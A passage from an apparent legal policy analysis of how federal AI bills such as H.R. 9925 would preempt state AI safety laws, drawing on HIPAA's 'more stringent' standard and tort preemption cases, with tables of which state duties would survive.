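The "floor preemption" in Trahan's November outline has a precedent in the medical privacy rules under HIPAA, a 1996 health insurance statute. Those rules displace a state provision only if it is "contrary" to the federal one, meaning that a hospital can't obey both or that the state provision obstructs the federal statute's aims. Even a contrary provision survives if it protects medical privacy and is "more stringent" than the federal rule.

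The regulations define "more stringent" separately for different kinds of provision:

- A limit on sharing records is more stringent if it forbids sharing that the federal rules allow, with exceptions such as sharing with the patient.
- A rule on patients' access is more stringent if it gives them greater rights to see or correct their records.
- A record-keeping rule is more stringent if it requires more detail or longer storage.
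- Any other rule is more stringent if it gives the patient more privacy.

Courts compare individual provisions, so a state can keep a strict consent rule and lose a lax one from the same statute.

The federal health department can exempt some state laws for purposes such as preventing fraud, but it doesn't rule on whether a state law is more stringent than HIPAA. It proposed giving advisory opinions on that question but dropped the idea when it finished the rules in 2000. Hospitals and their lawyers have to judge first, and if someone sues, a court decides. For example, Florida required nursing homes to give a dead resident's records to a spouse and certain other people who asked for them. Some homes refused, and the state cited them. In *OPIS Management v. Secretary* (2013), a federal appeals court sided with the homes because Florida's law allowed far more sharing than HIPAA does.

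A federal floor for AI that copied HIPAA's word "contrary" would displace only state laws that conflict with it. It would leave California's slower deadline for incident reports in place, because a developer that meets H.R. 9925's deadline also meets California's. Trahan's version, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, would displace weaker state laws even if they don't conflict with it.

A stricter rule is also harder to identify in AI safety than in medical privacy, where the rules mostly protect the patient's control over information. Making developers publish every detail of their tests for biological weapons risks would tell the public more, but it might also help attackers. Confidential reports tell the public less, but developers may be more candid in them. Congress could avoid many disputes by listing what counts as stricter, such as a shorter deadline, a wider definition of an incident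 or coverage of more developers.

Congress could instead let the Under Secretary of Commerce decide which state AI laws are protective enough to keep. This would be quicker than waiting for courts, but a president who opposed those laws could appoint an Under Secretary who would keep few of them.

### Ten kinds of obligation

In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), DLA Piper expected that the June draft would not affect laws on companion bots, though Bullock was less sure.

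The table applies the bills and the court cases to ten kinds of state obligation. It assumes that section 9 covers existing laws, as its sponsors intend, and that a federal floor would keep the duties in H.R. 9925 and compare individual provisions. "Falls" means the state could no longer enforce the duty. A dagger (†) marks the author's reading. Trahan had not released the text of her revised bill by late November, so every verdict in the last column is also the author's reading.

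| State obligation | Great American AI Act draft | Section 9 of H.R. 9925 | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier frameworks and transparency reports | Falls: they concern how developers test and release models | Falls, except for facts unrelated to catastrophic risk† | Stricter provisions survive |
| Incident reports | Falls for incidents before release; uncertain afterwards† | Falls: a listed subject | Mostly falls: the federal deadline is at least as short and the definition broader |
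| Audits | Falls: auditors check how developers handle risks before release | Falls: a listed subject | Survives where it covers more developers or asks for more |
| Company filings | Uncertain†: they concern ownership, but developers can't build models without them | Uncertain†: the text mentions registration only under audits | Survives where it asks for more |
| Whistleblower protection | Probably survives†: it regulates employment | Probably survives†: outside the three subjects | Survives: no federal equivalent |
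| Training-data disclosure | Falls, in Bullock's view | Probably survives†: little connection to catastrophic risk | Survives: no federal equivalent |
| Chatbot and child-safety rules | Mostly survives; uncertain if a rule forces changes to training | Survives for minors, and probably for adults† | Survives |
| Rules for uses such as hiring | Employers' duties probably survive†; developers' duties probably fall | Survives†: outside the three subjects | Survives |
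| State procurement terms | Probably survives†: the state is a customer | Survives: an express exception | Survives |
| Tort and consumer protection law | Survives: generally applicable law | Survives, unless a claim conflicts with the federal scheme† | Survives, with the same risk of conflict |

Section 9 might preempt only part of a transparency report. It covers a disclosure about a model's characteristics only if the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk. A list of the languages a model supports does not, so California could perhaps still require it after losing the power to require a summary of weapons tests. A court might instead treat the report as one document with one purpose and preempt all of it.

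The company filings in New York and Illinois are hard to classify because both states forbid a large developer to build or operate a frontier model without filing. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the June draft had no equivalent filing. H.R. 9925 adds a federal registry, which suggests that its sponsors wanted to replace the state filings. But section 9 mentions registration only when it describes what outside auditors may assess. The section also requires a connection to reducing catastrophic risk, and a list of people who own 5 percent of a company has little connection to that goal.

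Whistleblower protection isn't a disclosure, audit or incident report by the developer. The part most vulnerable to preemption may be SB 53's rule that large developers give an employee who reports a danger monthly updates on the developer's investigation. A developer could argue that these updates are disclosures to an "other person" about how it manages catastrophic risks. That argument wouldn't affect the ban on firing the employee for reporting.

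Whether chatbot rules survive for adult users depends on how courts read the incident-reporting subject. California's SB 243, as passed in 2025, requires operators to tell the state each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. A company that also developed its chatbot's model could argue that these are reports of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". The exception for minors wouldn't protect the rule as it applies to adults. The rule should still survive, because the heading of that subject refers to frontier AI and a referral usually means that a safeguard worked.

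The Supreme Court usually gives states more freedom when they act as customers. In a 1993 case about the clean-up of Boston Harbor, it let a Massachusetts agency require its contractors to accept a particular labour agreement. In 1986, it stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that repeatedly broke federal labour law, because the state was trying to punish them rather than get better goods. California could therefore require an audit of a model it buys. Refusing to buy from any company that had ever released an unaudited model would be riskier, especially under the June draft, because the Future of Privacy Forum's list of the draft's exceptions doesn't include procurement.

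### Do conduct-based duties last longer?

The duties most likely to be preempted are those in the frontier laws, which have compute and revenue thresholds, while negligence and consumer protection law have none. But neither federal proposal makes preemption depend on whether a state law has a size threshold, so this pattern is not a reason for legislatures to replace thresholds with rules on conduct. The next table shows separately each law's threshold, its subject, and whether it singles out AI developers. The last column gives the author's reading of section 9 for developers of frontier models.

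| State rule | Size threshold? | Singles out AI developers? | Subject | Under section 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's risk summaries | Yes | Yes | Catastrophic risk | Falls |
| The same summaries from every developer (imaginary) | No | Yes | Catastrophic risk | Falls |
| SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Catastrophic risk | Probably falls |
| Consumer protection law applied to the same false statement | No | No | Deception | Survives |
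| California's SB 942 on AI watermarks | Yes | Yes | AI-generated media | Survives |
| The child protection plan in Utah's HB 286 | Yes | Yes | Child safety | Survives |
| California's AB 2013 | No | Yes | Training data | Probably survives |

In these three cases, an obligation's subject explains whether it survives preemption better than its threshold does. SB 53's risk summaries would be preempted even without the law's thresholds, because they would still be disclosures about catastrophic risk. SB 942 survives although it applies only to systems with more than a million monthly users. Utah's child protection plan fits a savings clause even though the bill set three thresholds for it.

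A ban on false statements is more likely to survive preemption if it applies to all businesses than if it singles out AI developers. Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help anyone make a nerve agent, when its own tests show that it can. SB 53 forbids that statement in a rule written for frontier developers, so section 9 probably preempts the rule. The state's consumer protection law also forbids the statement, but it covers deception by any business, so section 9's exception for generally applicable law protects it. *Cipollone* made a similar distinction when it allowed fraud claims, because the duty not to deceive people isn't a duty "based on smoking and health".

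Conduct-based laws are less likely to survive under the June draft. Neither TRAIGA nor AB 2013 has a size threshold, but Bullock lists both as almost certain to be preempted because they regulate what developers do before release. A rule about how employers use hiring software would be safer, even if it covered only companies with more than 500 employees, because it regulates using a model rather than developing one.

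The claim seems convincing because legislatures have mostly used compute thresholds in laws about catastrophic risk, which the federal sponsors also want to regulate. If states had used compute thresholds in watermark laws but not in catastrophic risk laws, the pattern would probably be reversed.

The threshold that matters under section 9 is the federal one, since states could probably still require disclosures and audits from developers below it. A state could therefore preserve more of its power by lowering its own threshold than by removing it, although only over smaller models.

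A state might instead write a catastrophic risk law in general terms. For example, it could require any business to report within 72 hours if it loses control of a product that could kill more than 50 people. Such a law would also apply to chemical plants and dams, so the state could argue that it doesn't target AI developers. That argument would be much weaker if the law exempted every other industry, since *National Meat* suggests that courts would look at how the law works in practice.

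### When a lawsuit is really about training

Tort law is the hardest case because a plaintiff can use a general duty to challenge a specific choice in how a developer built its model. Suppose a hacker uses a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured as a result. She sues the developer for negligence, arguing that it should have trained the model to refuse requests for attack code.

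Under the June draft, the developer would argue that the patient's claim regulates development. The draft defines development to include choosing what to train a model for, and a large verdict would push every developer to train differently. *Bates* helps the patient only to a limited extent, because a jury could have found Dow liable for its product's design without deciding anything about the label, while her claim is directly about training.

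Her better argument is that the draft exempts generally applicable law, and negligence law applies to hospitals and carmakers as well as AI companies. The Supreme Court also read a similar clause narrowly in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002). The husband of a woman killed by a motorboat's propeller had sued the engine's maker for not fitting a guard. Federal law barred states from enforcing a different boat safety "law or regulation", and the Court unanimously held that those words didn't include judge-made law. The June draft used the same phrase, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

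The wording of H.R. 9925 is less helpful to her because it also covers any "other requirement", and *Riegel* held that "requirement" normally includes tort duties. But her claim would still survive section 9 because careless training isn't one of the three subjects, and also because the bill protects general requirements that don't target AI developers.

A claim that the developer should have warned the public is more vulnerable to preemption. Suppose the attack shut down hospitals across a state and killed 60 patients, and their families argue that the developer should have disclosed what its tests had found. Section 9 covers disclosures about catastrophic risk, so only the exception for general law would protect the claim. If the foreseeable harm had been limited to one hospital and a handful of patients, the risk wouldn't have been catastrophic under the bill, and the families wouldn't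 need the exception.

The developer could still argue conflict preemption, as Honda did in the airbag case. H.R. 9925 lets developers redact their public reports to protect security and public safety. A developer that had lawfully redacted the details of a dangerous ability could argue that a jury shouldn't punish it for not publishing them. This defence would be strong against a claim that it should have published instructions for an attack, but much weaker if it could have given hospitals a general warning.

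The bill gives immunity to licensed verification organisations but not to developers, which is good evidence that its sponsors meant to leave these suits against developers alone. If they had wanted to block them, they could have extended the same immunity to developers.

### Displacement and replacement

H.R. 9925 has its own version of most of the state duties it would displace, so developers would still have those duties even if states could no longer enforce them. The main exception is companies that are large under state law but don't spend enough on AI to be large under the federal bill.

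Only three states have frontier laws, but the attorney general of any state could opt in to enforcing the House bill. Ohio's attorney general, for example, would gain a power that the state legislature has never granted. An attorney general who thought a very large developer had redacted too much of its assessment report could ask the Under Secretary for a review and would get a decision within 30 days.

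This power has limits. Only the US Attorney General could go to court to enforce an emergency order against a dangerous model. States would also give up the ability to change the duties. If New York's DIGIT office learned from an incident that developers should report a new kind of failure, it could no longer write a rule requiring that and would have to persuade the federal government to act.

The June draft would have replaced a smaller share of the state rules it preempted. It included federal versions of the frontier laws but not of state rules on training data. Whether a duty survives is the same legal question for a training-data rule as for an incident-reporting rule, but a state's residents would lose much more if the training-data rule were preempted, because no federal rule would replace it.

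Whistleblower protection would probably survive in California and Illinois, but other states would still lack it. The June draft protected employees and contractors throughout the AI industry who reported violations of federal AI law. Bullock thought this was too narrow because building a dangerous model may be legal. H.R. 9925 dropped the draft's protection.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that the public can report incidents through the bill's confidential channel. An employee could therefore report a loss of control to the Under Secretary, but the bill wouldn't stop the company from firing her for it. In Texas, she would have to rely on whatever protection the state's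 general employment law gave her.
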